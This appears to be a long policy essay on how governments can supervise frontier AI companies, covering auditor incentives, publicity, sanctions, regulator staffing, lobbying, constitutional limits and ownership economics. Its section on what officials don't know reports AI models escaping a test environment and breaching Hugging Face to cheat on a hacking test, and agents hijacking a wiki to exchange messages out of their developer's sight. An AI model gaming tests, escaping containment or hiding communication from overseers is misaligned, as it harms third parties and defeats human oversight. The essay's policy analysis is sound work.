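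Under the old system, 29% of audits wrongly reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly when the plant didn't choose and pay them, so the improvement probably didn't come just from the new system attracting more honest auditors.

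The plants then cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings normally vary), with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Those plants had the most to lose from an accurate report because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. Better information changed conduct here partly because the regulator was willing to act on it.

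The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. A government that copied only the central fund might get a much smaller improvement. The researchers also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

Even so, AI auditing has the same conflict of interest. A developer that hires its own auditor, as the companies in September's White House accord will, can choose a lenient one and replace a strict one. Gujarat's three-year limit did not fix this. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers should be harder to influence, but the act would be stronger if it also assigned them to developers and paid them from an industry levy.

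Checking auditors by repeating a sample of their work would be harder for AI than for pollution. Two engineers who test the same chimney should get similar readings. Two teams could likewise run the same hacking test on the same version of a model, and a regulator could reward auditors whose results were reproduced. But much of an AI audit consists of judgements, such as whether a safety plan is adequate, on which honest auditors may disagree.

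### Publicity

In 2009 OSHA began sending press releases to local newspapers and trade magazines about employers with large fines. The cutoff was $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the rest. An employer fined $41,000 is much like one fined $39,000, so comparing what happened after fines just above and just below the cutoff shows the effect of the publicity.

Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release about a workplace's violations did. Workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres of the publicised one then had 73% fewer violations, according to the American Economic Association's summary, *Regulation by shaming* (2020). The effect weakened with distance but extended up to 50 kilometres, according to *One Press Release on OSHA Violations Yields Compliance Equal to 210 Inspections*,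 an article from Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy. In the same article, Johnson recounts that a former OSHA chief had heard from company lawyers that their clients feared a press release more than a fine.

The estimate of 210 inspections is less certain than the finding that publicity helps. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2017), an earlier draft, reported the same 73% drop but equated it to "at least 40" inspections. The comparison depends heavily on how much effect an ordinary inspection is assumed to have.

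Publicity worked only where unions were strong, most likely because workers used the news to demand safer conditions and employers improved safety early to avoid the confrontation. AI researchers rarely belong to unions, but they have leverage because they are scarce and can easily move to a competitor. A report that a company had skipped a safety test might therefore worry it more than a $1 million fine would.

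Publicity may have a smaller effect in AI. A local factory owner may not have known that OSHA was active nearby until reading about it in the newspaper, but frontier developers already follow their regulators closely, and their mistakes are often in the news. Publicity also can't help with breaches that nobody outside the company discovers.

Fines can also influence companies that weren't fined. Johnson's draft cites a study by Shimshack and Ward, who found that environmental inspections leading to a fine substantially reduced violations across the state, while inspections without a fine had no detectable effect. Gray and Shimshack (2011) reviewed the research in *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement* and concluded that enforcement reduces both violations and emissions. The finding on emissions is important because a company can satisfy an inspector by improving its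 paperwork.

### Escalating sanctions

If a regulator responds to a suspected violation with its largest fine, it may make a cooperative company hostile, but if it only ever persuades, a cynical company will ignore it. In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed that the regulator start with advice and persuasion, then move to warnings, fines, criminal charges and finally suspending or revoking the company's licence. The regulator moves up this scale when the company refuses to cooperate and back down when it starts cooperating.

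They drew this as a pyramid because most cases should end at the bottom. Persuasion works better when everyone knows that the regulator can put a company out of business, so severe penalties have an effect even if the regulator rarely uses them. The steps in between matter as well, because a regulator that can only send a polite letter or close the company will usually send the letter, and the company will know it.

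The evidence for Braithwaite's approach is encouraging but indirect. *What Works* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 80 estimates from 58 studies of laws, punishments, regulatory policies and combinations of these. It is the journal version of *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration. Among the single measures, only regulatory policies significantly deterred companies, and not in every type of study. The researchers favoured a mix of measures, which they likened to Braithwaite's approach.

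Support for a mix of measures doesn't show that a regulator should apply them in a particular order. To test that, researchers would need to compare regulators who escalate step by step with those who start in the middle. Braithwaite's *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016) welcomed the review but acknowledged that the available studies had limits for most of its tests.

The EU has most of the enforcement pyramid, from informal questions up to the withdrawal of a model. California has far fewer steps under SB 53, and the highest is a small fine. In June 2026, the federal government could withdraw Anthropic's models but had no moderate penalty to threaten first, so after Amodei reportedly refused a voluntary withdrawal, officials went straight to a mandatory one.

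Step-by-step escalation suits companies that the regulator will deal with for years, such as frontier developers. But it takes time. If a model's weights could leak next week, a regulator can't spend three months on letters and meetings, so it needs the right to skip steps in an emergency.

### Rare harms and uncertain causes

Researchers could measure the effect of workplace inspections because dangerous workplaces have injuries every year, but AI catastrophes might be extremely rare. If each of five developers had a one in 1,000 chance of causing one in a given year, the industry would have one about every 200 years on average. Nobody could tell from the number of catastrophes whether inspections had reduced that risk by 9% or by half.

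Regulators would have to count more common events instead, such as models escaping from tests, data thefts, and safety checks that a company promised but didn't finish. Inspections will probably reduce these, much as they reduce violations elsewhere. It is less certain that fewer small incidents would lower the chance of a catastrophe, since the two may have different causes. A company could also become very good at avoiding the incidents that inspectors count.

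Fines and lawsuits are especially weak deterrents when harm is hard to trace. If investigators can trace only a tenth of the damage hackers do with a company's model back to that model, the company will expect to pay at most a tenth of the cost. Becker would make the penalty ten times as large, but for a serious disaster that would soon exceed what the company owns. The case for requiring precautions before release is therefore stronger in AI than in workplace safety, where the injured person and the employer are usually easy to identify.

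Regulators depend on developers to report their own incidents, as the EU did with the summer's break-ins, so the company largely determines what Becker called the chance of conviction. If the Commission imposed a huge fine for every reported incident, other companies would have a strong reason to keep quiet. Regulators can reduce this problem by punishing concealment much more heavily than a promptly reported accident, and by protecting employees who report what their company has hidden. The EU's maximum fine is the same for concealment as for a reported accident, so the Commission would have to distinguish between them when it sets the amount.

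## What limits state control of very large technology companies?

A well-designed penalty achieves little if officials learn of a breach too late or are afraid to punish it. Both problems are worse with very large technology companies because they employ most of the people who understand their products and have a powerful home government to defend them. Some of these limits are hard to remove, but others exist only because legislators haven't funded enough staff.

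### What officials don't know

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Two of them, including its flagship, Sol, escaped from the test environment through an unknown flaw in another company's software and broke into Hugging Face's systems. They did this to cheat on the test, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It published an account on 16 July and reported the attack to the police without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI identified itself five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Brussels also learned of OpenAI's role from OpenAI. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology companies, objected that "self-reporting by the party at fault is not verification".

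Another case was even harder to detect. In the spring, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) took over an abandoned German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, leaving about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers found the posts before OpenAI or the AI Office did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI's leaders knew about the incident for weeks before the company confirmed it on 5 September. The company also failed to send the EU a required report about a May escape that reached RubyGems, a public library of software packages, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

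The wiki case weakens the usual assumption that a company knows what its models are doing. Until OpenAI noticed the takeover, a duty to report incidents promptly could not have helped, and a government that owned OpenAI and read all its internal reports wouldn't have known about it either.

Outsiders can learn a lot quickly once they have access to a company. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total after the Hugging Face hack. They produced a 91-page analysis and wrote that, apart from redactions they identified, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026), whereas a regulator with a right of access could choose which dates to examine.

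The Commission's attempts to study Anthropic's Mythos model show why that legal right is useful. By 11 May, officials had met Anthropic four or five times without discussing access, Reuters reported, although OpenAI had already offered access to its own cybersecurity model. A Commission spokesperson warned that month that the office would secure access after August if it needed to, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In June, less than two months before the Commission could demand access, Anthropic agreed to share Mythos. The approaching deadline probably helped, though Anthropic may have had other reasons.

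### Staff and pay

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began in August. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a Commission official who put the number at 38, with another 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 145 in the whole office. OpenAI and Anthropic each employ thousands of people. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

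Thirty-six people are too few to supervise the more than 30 companies that received the Commission's August requests. They could do much more by concentrating on the five leading developers, with about seven people for each. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French AI safety organisation, has urged the office to do roughly that. An American nuclear plant may have only two resident inspectors, though they can call on a much larger agency.

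For regulators, civil service pay is a bigger obstacle than the total cost of staff. Even at €200,000 a person, the 38 extra staff would cost €7.6 million a year, less than 1% of the €890 million that the Commission fined Google in July. But most US federal pay scales stop just below $200,000, and Britain's AI Security Institute has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000. Frontier developers often advertise research jobs at $300,000 or more, excluding shares. Some people accept the lower salary because they want to do public work, but a regulator that relies on this will struggle to replace them when they leave.

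The American and British testing bodies have also had unstable leadership. In April, while Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, was completing the paperwork to run CAISI, the Commerce Department reportedly withdrew its offer (Transformer, *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*). The centre's chief resigned in July. After the Hugging Face hack, a White House official told MLex that the centre could "certainly benefit" from more resources but that hiring was difficult. In Britain, a government reshuffle the same month left the AI Security Institute without an announced home department, according to MINT Research's *Regulation and Governance* (2026). The institute has more than 100 technical staff but no legal power to demand a model.

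More staff would not fully solve the problem of speed. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a company facing restrictions can say it has fixed the problem, or that it has shut down the model and is using another. A six-month investigation may end up describing a model that is no longer in use.

### Governments as customers

A government that depends on a company's product is less free to punish the company. For example, the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos while the Pentagon officially treated Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. It is difficult to threaten a supplier convincingly while asking for more of its product, though officials may have decided that the two policies dealt with different dangers.

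The Cairo Review notes that AI companies also depend on governments for help with chips, electricity, building permits and access to foreign markets. A government can use a data centre permit as leverage without passing an AI law. This may be effective, but officials can abuse it by delaying permits for reasons unrelated to safety.

Cloud companies further complicate state control. Amazon, Microsoft and Google host other developers' models, invest in some of those developers and compete with them. The Cairo Review suggests that they may become "quasi-regulators", since Amazon's warning reportedly set off the June shutdown of Anthropic's models. A cloud company can see unusual activity early and cut off access faster than an official can issue an order, but it has its own commercial interests. Many public services also run on the same clouds, so a government that punished a cloud company by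 suspending its services could cut off its own hospitals' access to their records.

### Lobbying, elections and regulatory capture

AI companies and their investors entered the 2026 elections with far more money than the groups that want stricter rules. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes most state AI laws, had raised about $125 million by the end of 2025. Much of it came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The fund first targeted Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, showing other legislators that supporting such a law could bring them well-funded opposition. Meta separately planned to spend $65 million on state elections.

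Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that favours AI safety rules. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* later reported that Anthropic's donations could not be used to influence elections, leaving candidates who favour stricter rules even further behind. Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, compared with about $3 million each for OpenAI and Anthropic.

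This money has not stopped legislation. New York and Illinois both passed AI laws, and the bills in Congress became stricter during 2026. The money more likely influenced what the laws contain. The industry lobbied for changes like those that weakened New York's RAISE Act before it became law, but the governor may also have wanted some of them for other reasons.

The economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) gives the classic explanation of regulatory capture. A rule that costs each citizen a dollar may be worth millions to one company, so the company tracks every detail while most citizens ignore it. Stigler concluded that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit, but this is too sweeping, since AI companies have spent heavily trying to avoid rules.

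Bank supervision offers better evidence. *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca and colleagues, studied American banks whose federal and state examiners took turns on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners were about twice as likely as state examiners to lower a bank's safety rating. Both examined the same banks, so differences between banks can't explain the gap. State examiners seemed more worried about the local economy and sometimes had fewer resources. The study found no sign that they were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking.

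For AI, this suggests that banning regulators from taking industry jobs would not solve the larger problem. Officials who see their country's AI companies as essential to growth or to competition with China may be lenient without any bribe or job offer. The people who decide whether a model is safe should therefore be separate from those who promote the industry, but the US Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, does both.

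There is less evidence on AI itself. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Most worried about companies setting the agenda and lobbying for weak rules. The interviews identify ways companies might influence policy but don't measure how often they succeed.

### Constitutional limits in the United States

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the government to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him less than two months later, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, because Congress had not authorised the seizure. A president who tried to take over an AI company by decree would face the same objection unless Congress passed a law authorising it.

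If the US government took over an AI company, the Fifth Amendment would require it to compensate the owners. Judging by the value of the OpenAI Foundation's stake, buying out one leading developer could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Ordinary regulation seldom requires compensation, even when it makes a company less valuable.

Rules that let outsiders onto a company's property are more vulnerable to legal challenge. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organisers onto their land without compensating the farmers. But the court said a government can usually require reasonable inspections as a condition of a permit. Congress would therefore give embedded evaluators a firmer legal basis if it made their access a condition of a licence.

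The First Amendment protects companies' speech, and courts have not settled whether it covers what a chatbot writes. Even a disclosure rule can violate it. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. A duty to report the results of a hacking test would be easier to defend because the results are facts about a product's safety, while a rule about what a chatbot may say about politicians would be much harder.

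Courts have also reduced agencies' freedom to interpret their own powers. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges have decided what an unclear statute means instead of accepting any reasonable interpretation by the agency. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic and political importance. An agency that used an old consumer protection law to license frontier models would probably lose in court. A new law could avoid much of this risk by stating plainly what the regulator may do.

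Anthropic's case against the Pentagon is the clearest test of these limits in AI so far. According to MINT Research (2026), the memorandum justifying the measures against Anthropic was dated 2 March, after the government had taken two of the three disputed actions. Judge Rita Lin called the justification "slim", but the appeals court accepted the Pentagon's concerns under a different statute. Judges are more willing to trust officials on national security, so they may uphold an emergency order against a model on evidence too weak to support an ordinary safety rule.

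### Trade threats and foreign models

Most frontier developers are American, so other governments have to regulate companies that the US government may defend. *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules* (Foo, 2026) reports that 25 members of Congress asked President Trump on 21 July 2026 to open trade investigations into the EU's technology rules. Two days later, the European Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, which governs how the largest online platforms treat competitors and customers. Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with tariffs and an investigation under Section 301, which lets the US retaliate against unfair foreign trade practices.

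Tariffs put pressure on people outside the dispute. In *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？* (Feng, 2026), the trade specialist Yan Guangpu says that European exporters in unrelated industries might suffer most. A winemaker who could lose American customers, for example, has a strong reason to ask Brussels not to act against Google.

The Commission is still enforcing its rules. It began using its AI Act powers in August and designated ChatGPT a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act shortly before the wiki story broke, according to Euronews (2026). That act requires the largest online services to assess and reduce risks to the public. The threats may still have influenced the size of the fines. Google's fine was about 0.25% of its parent company's annual revenue, while the legal maximum is 10%. But the Commission rarely fines companies close to the maximum, so the small fine is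 weak evidence that the Commission was intimidated.

Companies can also keep a product out of a market. Meta launched its social network Threads in the EU five months after releasing it in the United States. Apple announced in 2024 that it would delay several AI features in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, and released most of them there the following spring. The delays annoyed customers but were temporary, because the companies wanted access to the EU's 450 million people. A delay also does less harm to a safety regulator's aims than to a competition regulator's, since it may give the company time to finish its tests.

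Customers who lose access to an American model can switch to an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run. After the Hugging Face hack, the company's security team wanted to use leading commercial models to analyse the attack, but the models' safeguards could not distinguish an "incident responder from an attacker", according to Notes by Lex, a personal site. The team instead used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to examine more than 17,000 recorded events. In this case the developers' own safeguards led to the switch, but a strict government rule could have the same effect. Governments can still regulate the businesses that use open-weight models and the cloud companies that host them, but they can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

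### Enforcement against Google, Meta, Apple, TikTok and X

Governments have tried to control very large technology companies for much longer than they have regulated AI. Most of these attempts concern competition or privacy, but they show what authorities can make companies of this size do.

| Case | What changed | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| US case over Google's search monopoly | Court banned exclusive distribution deals and ordered Google to share some search data; Google kept its Chrome browser | Both sides appealed in early 2026 |
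| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) case to separate Instagram and WhatsApp from Meta | Nothing | Meta won in November 2025; the FTC appealed in January 2026 |
| FTC's $5 billion privacy settlement with Facebook (2019) | New board committee, outside assessor and a much larger privacy programme | 20-year order still in force; FTC alleged violations in 2023 |
| EU Digital Markets Act fines on Apple (€500 million) and Meta (€200 million), April 2025 | Apple let app developers promote cheaper offers elsewhere, with new fees; Meta offered less personalised advertising | Both companies challenged their fines in court |
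| EU Digital Markets Act fine on Google (€890 million), July 2026 | Google had 60 days to stop favouring its own services in search and to let app developers promote outside offers | Commission threatened daily fines if Google failed to comply |
| EU Digital Services Act case against TikTok Lite, 2024 | TikTok withdrew a feature that paid people to watch videos | Withdrawal legally binding since August 2024 |
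| EU Digital Services Act fine on X (€120 million), December 2025 | X had to propose changes to its paid verification badges | X challenged the fine in court |

Attempts to break up companies did worst. In the cases against Google and Meta, the market changed faster than the courts could act. The US government sued Google in October 2020 and won in August 2024, but in September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta refused to make the company sell Chrome. Google can still pay Apple to make its search engine the default, as long as the deal isn't exclusive. Mehta was cautious partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search. In the Meta case, the FTC had to prove that the company was still a monopoly, but Judge James Boasberg found that TikTok and YouTube had become real competitors.

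Authorities did better when they demanded a specific change that they could check. The Commission opened its case against TikTok Lite on 22 April 2024 and threatened to suspend the rewards feature. TikTok suspended it two days later. Getting TikTok to give up a minor product in a few countries was much easier than making Google change how it ranks search results. The case still suggests that a credible threat to interrupt a product can work within days, as the June directive did with Anthropic.

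The 2019 Facebook settlement is the closest precedent for AI safety because it tried to change how a company makes decisions. The FTC required Facebook to set up an independent privacy committee on its board and review the risks of new products. Mark Zuckerberg also had to certify compliance personally every quarter. The $5 billion penalty was about 9% of Facebook's previous year's revenue, yet the company's shares rose when news of it leaked. Facebook, now Meta, hired many more privacy staff and reports spending billions of dollars on the programme.

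It is harder to tell whether the settlement protected users. In 2023 the FTC accused Meta of failing to comply fully with it and of misleading parents about who could contact their children in its Messenger Kids app. Meta disputed this and fought the FTC's proposed new restrictions in court. An AI company could create a large safety department, hold every required meeting and still release a model too early, so a regulator would have to check some of the company's decisions as well as its paperwork.

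### A small industry with enormous data centres

Frontier AI may still be easier to supervise than most industries. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that regulators need to watch only five to ten very large companies. Training a frontier model requires huge data centres, which are hard to hide and which few companies can afford. Belfield estimates that a single training run in 2030 could use 5 gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people.

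The supply of chips is highly concentrated. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each type of equipment on the main international list of nuclear exports has between six and 59 manufacturers. Governments could make inspections a condition of buying large numbers of advanced chips. Developers would find this harder to disregard than a fine they can afford, because they need chips to train their next models.

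Belfield acknowledges that the argument depends on frontier models continuing to need enormous computing power. The argument would be much weaker if better methods let companies train dangerous models with far fewer chips or spread the training across many small data centres.

Regulators also can't learn what a model does once it exists by counting chips. OpenAI was one of the most closely watched companies in the world when its models broke into Hugging Face, and nobody could have predicted the break-in from the number of chips in its data centres. Each company is also harder to punish because there are so few. Shutting down one of five frontier developers would affect millions of customers, possibly including the government, whereas a safety inspector can close one warehouse without disrupting the economy. Belfield's argument is therefore stronger for inspections and training permits than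 for long shutdowns.

### Limits that would remain under state ownership

A government that bought a frontier developer would no longer have to fight the company's lobbyists or persuade it to hand over documents. But the government would still depend on managers to explain what the documents contained and on researchers to notice when a model had escaped. If civil service pay rules applied, many of those researchers might leave. The company would also need chips and perhaps cloud services from private suppliers.

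A state-owned AI company would face political pressure from other sources. Ministers would have a financial reason to want early releases, and the armed forces might want a model that its safety team considered unready. Foreign customers might trust the company less, because they would be sending their data to another country's government. The EU could still fine it, and Washington would have even more reason to retaliate.

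State ownership could add a legal limit on the government's control. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court held that Amtrak had to respect the First Amendment because the government had created the railway for public purposes and kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors. A private developer can make its chatbot refuse to discuss an election, but if courts treated a nationalised developer like Amtrak, users could sue the government for censorship over the same refusal.

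## What can an owner do that a regulator cannot?

A government that bought a frontier developer would gain its residual control rights, which are the rights to decide whatever laws and contracts leave open. Economists have studied these rights for 40 years, and their models specify fairly precisely when owning a company achieves more than regulating it.

### Deciding what the rules leave open

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, start from the cost of writing contracts. Two companies that work together can agree on a price and a delivery date, but they can't foresee everything that might come up, or describe it all clearly enough for a court to enforce. Somebody has to decide what the contract leaves out, and Grossman and Hart define the owner as the party who does.

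In their example, a publisher hires a printer to produce a fixed number of copies of a book. The publisher then learns that another print run would be profitable, but the contract doesn't provide for one, so whoever owns the printing press decides whether it happens. If the printer owns it, the publisher will probably still get the books, because both can gain from a deal, but the printer can demand a larger share of the profit. A publisher who expects this has less reason to spend money promoting the book. Ownership therefore affects how much each side invests beforehand, as well as who decides matters the contract doesn't cover.

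A law, like a contract, leaves gaps. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, note that any regulatory policy can be treated as an incomplete contract between the government and a company. If the law requires a developer to test a model but doesn't cover ambiguous results, the company decides how to handle them, whereas a government that owned the company could make that decision itself.

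Hart and colleagues illustrate the difference with an extreme case, a country that has sold its nuclear weapons to a private company. Officials who suspect a general in the state's own forces of treason can dismiss the general at once. If they suspected the company, they would have to wait for a clear breach of contract, and "this might be too late".

Legislators can let regulators, too, act when a company has broken no rule, as they have with bank examiners and as the draft SAFE AI Act would do for AI. These powers give the state part of an owner's control without any shares, but they cover only the decisions specified in the law, and a court can demand the regulator's reasons. An owner with enough votes can also change the research plan, the budget and the chief executive, and seldom has to justify it to a judge.

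Grossman and Hart add two qualifications. Buying a company doesn't in itself reveal anything new about it, because an independent company can agree to any audit that an owner could order, though they allow that the right to audit may sometimes be one of the things a contract leaves open. An owner also can't make a binding promise to interfere only when it would help, because residual control covers the decisions that nobody could list in advance. Managers who expect interference have less reason to put effort into the business.

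### When ownership makes no difference

David Sappington and Joseph Stiglitz worked out the opposite case in *Privatization, Information and Incentives* (1987), showing that under certain conditions a government can get everything it wants from a private company by auctioning the right to produce. The government promises to pay the winner what each level of output is worth to society. The winner then gains a dollar whenever society gains a dollar, so it makes the choices that society would want. Competition leads bidders to offer all the profit they expect to make, so the public gets that money back at the start.

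This works if at least two companies bid, know equally little about what production will cost, don't collude and are indifferent to risk. The government must also be able to measure the output, put a value on it and keep its promise for years.

Frontier AI meets hardly any of these conditions. There are only a few possible bidders, and each knows its own technology better than the others. Nobody can put a reliable price on a slightly lower chance of catastrophe, and no company could pay for a trillion-dollar disaster. Governments also struggle to bind their successors. If a company expects a later government to rewrite the terms once its data centres are built, it will build fewer of them.

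The irrelevance result is still a useful check on arguments for nationalisation. Laffont (1994) argues in *Comment on "Public versus Regulated Private Enterprise," by Willig* that any imperfection in how a government manages a public company reappears in how it regulates a private one. If a country's officials are too few or too timid to regulate a developer, buying the developer puts the same officials in charge of it. Supporters of ownership have to identify a decision that a rule can't cover and explain why the state would make that decision better than a private owner would.

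### Cutting costs and improving quality

Hart and colleagues built a model of such decisions. A government wants a service, such as a prison, and a manager runs it. The manager can put effort *e* into cutting costs and effort *i* into improving quality. The benefit to society and the cost of the service are

B = B₀ − b(e) + β(i)

C = C₀ − c(e)

Here c(e) is the money saved, b(e) is the quality lost by saving it, and β(i) is the value of the quality improvements after paying for them. The effort costs the manager e + i. The government and the manager can both see these amounts, but neither can prove them in court, so no contract can be based on them.

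Society does best when c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i is as large as possible. Each kind of effort should increase until one more unit of it brings exactly one more unit of benefit:

c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 and β′(i) = 1

(The mark ′ means the extra amount that comes from a little more effort.)

A private owner who runs the service can cut costs without permission. The owner keeps the whole saving, and the public bears the loss of quality. But the owner gets paid for a quality improvement only by negotiating with the government, and the model assumes that they split the gain equally. The private owner therefore chooses

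c′(e) = 1 and ½β′(i) = 1

which means too much cost-cutting and too little improvement.

A manager employed by the government needs its permission for both. The government takes the lost quality into account, so the two bargain over the net gain. However, once the manager has had a good idea, the government can hire somebody else to carry out part of it. The parameter λ (lambda) is the fraction of the gain that depends on this particular manager. It is 1 if the manager is irreplaceable and 0 if the government can do everything without them. The manager gets half of that fraction, and so chooses

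(λ/2)[c′(e) − b′(e)] = 1 and (λ/2)β′(i) = 1

which means too little of both kinds of effort.

Some invented numbers show what is at stake. Suppose that c = 8√e, b = 6√e, β = 8√i and λ = ½. For the private owner, c′(e) is 4/√e, which equals 1 when e is 16. For the public manager, a quarter of 1/√e has to equal 1, so e is only 1/16. (Hart and colleagues assume that damage grows at least in proportion to effort. Here it grows more slowly, which keeps the arithmetic simple, and the conditions above still give the right answers.)

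| | Cost-cutting effort | Quality effort | Net surplus from cost-cutting | Net surplus from quality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for society | 1 | 16 | 1 | 16 | 17 |
| Private ownership | 16 | 4 | −8 | 12 | 4 |
| Public ownership | 1/16 | 1 | about 0.4 | 7 | about 7.4 |

The private owner saves 32 with effort worth 16, for a gain of 16. But this also does damage worth 24, so society loses 8. Public ownership is better here, although the public manager achieves less than half of what is possible.

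If cost-cutting does less damage, private ownership produces more surplus. With b = 2√e and everything else unchanged, the private owner makes the same choices as before, but the total surplus rises to 20, compared with about 10.9 under public ownership. Hart and colleagues prove that costs are always lower under private ownership in their model, while quality can be higher or lower. Public ownership is better when cost-cutting does almost as much damage as it saves and the state loses few new ideas. They thought this was roughly true of prisons but not of rubbish collection, where a poorly trained crew does little harm.

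The answer also depends heavily on how hard the public manager is to replace (λ). If the manager were irreplaceable (λ = 1), public ownership in the first example would produce 12.75 instead of 7.4. Frontier researchers are hard to replace, which strengthens the case for public ownership, but only if the government lets them bargain for a share of what they create. Civil service pay rules might not allow that.

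The model also assumes that the damage from cutting costs never exceeds the savings. Hart and colleagues call this an important assumption, and it may well be false for frontier AI, where skipping a safeguard could increase the expected damage from a disaster by more than it saves. If so, the case for taking the decision away from a private owner is stronger than in the examples.

### Charging a private company for the damage

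The model has no fines, but it is easy to extend. Suppose a regulator can prove the damage in the first example and makes the private company pay a share *t* of it. The company now maximises 8√e − 6t√e − e when it cuts costs, so it chooses √e = 4 − 3t. Its quality effort stays the same and still contributes 12. The total surplus is

2(4 − 3t) − (4 − 3t)² + 12

With no charge (t = 0), this gives 4, as before. If the company pays for all the damage (t = 1), it cuts costs by the amount society would want, and the total rises to 13. Private ownership matches public ownership when t is about 0.21. In terms of Becker's theory of deterrence, a regulator that detected a quarter of the damage and charged the company the full cost of that quarter would do slightly better than a state owner.

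An enforceable rule can replace ownership where a regulator can prove the harm, even if the regulator misses some breaches. It can also work better than ownership, because the company stays private and keeps its stronger incentive to improve.

That incentive exists in the model because the government pays for improvements. An AI company's customers will pay for a more capable model, but few will pay extra to make a disaster affecting strangers slightly less likely. Suppose the quality effort in the example were safety work that nobody paid for. The private company would do none of it, and the total would be 1 even with t = 1, compared with 7.4 under public ownership. A regulator would then have to require or pay for the safety work, as well as penalise damage.

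Hart and colleagues argue that competition makes private companies look after quality if customers can judge it, as parents can to some extent with schools. People can tell whether a model writes good code but not whether its developer investigated a worrying test result, so competition doesn't ensure that developers investigate.

The figures for public ownership are also too favorable, because they are based on a government that wants what society wants. A government that mainly wanted to beat China would ignore much of the damage too, and would lose the advantage the model gives it. The economist Robert Willig argued that a private company's superior information makes it harder for a minister to use the company for a personal agenda. Laffont accepted that officials have such agendas but thought good democratic institutions could restrain them, which makes the choice of owner "more a matter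 of political science than of economics".

### What an outsider can prove about an AI company

Prison contracts give some idea of how much a rule can specify. Hart and colleagues examined the American Correctional Association's 463 standards for adult prisons. Those on food specify the number of meals, the calories and the time between meals, and a contractor would find them hard to evade. The standard on physical force allows it only "as a last resort", which leaves a lot of room to dispute whether a particular use of force was justified. The standards require 120 hours of training for new officers in their first year but specify little about its quality.

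Conduct at an AI company varies in the same way. It also matters whether an owner could see a problem that no outsider could prove, because the model gives ownership an advantage only in those cases. A rule is enough when a court can establish the facts, and owning shares doesn't help when the owner can't see them either.

| Conduct | Can an outsider prove it? | What could an owner add? |
|---|---|---|
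| Filing incident reports | Yes, from dates and documents, once somebody knows about the incident | Little |
| Running promised tests | Yes, from logs or by repeating the tests | An order for more tests if the results look worrying |
| Protecting model weights | Mostly, from access records and trial break-ins | More spending than the rules require |
| Research priorities | Partly, from the staff and computing assigned to safety | A choice of projects and people |
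| Care in judging test results | Rarely | Dismissal of managers who seem careless |
| Candour | Only if a false statement or a hidden document comes to light | Little, unless staff decide to speak up |

Research priorities are probably the best example of what an owner can do. A law could make every developer use a fifth of its computing for safety research, but a reluctant company could meet the target by relabelling work it was already doing. A regulator would have to prove that the work was not safety research, whereas an owner who understood the work could put someone else in charge.

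Heavy penalties for provable misconduct can also make a company's other conduct worse. Hart and colleagues cite work by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showing that a strong incentive to pursue one objective can lead people to neglect others. A developer facing a large fine for a late incident report might move its best safety researchers to paperwork.

Officials on site can see things that no contract describes. A 1990 contract for a private prison in Tennessee required three government employees to be there permanently, including one to monitor the contractor's performance. Embedded evaluators would do a similar job at an AI company. If the law also let them act on what they saw without proving a breach, the government would have much of an owner's advantage.

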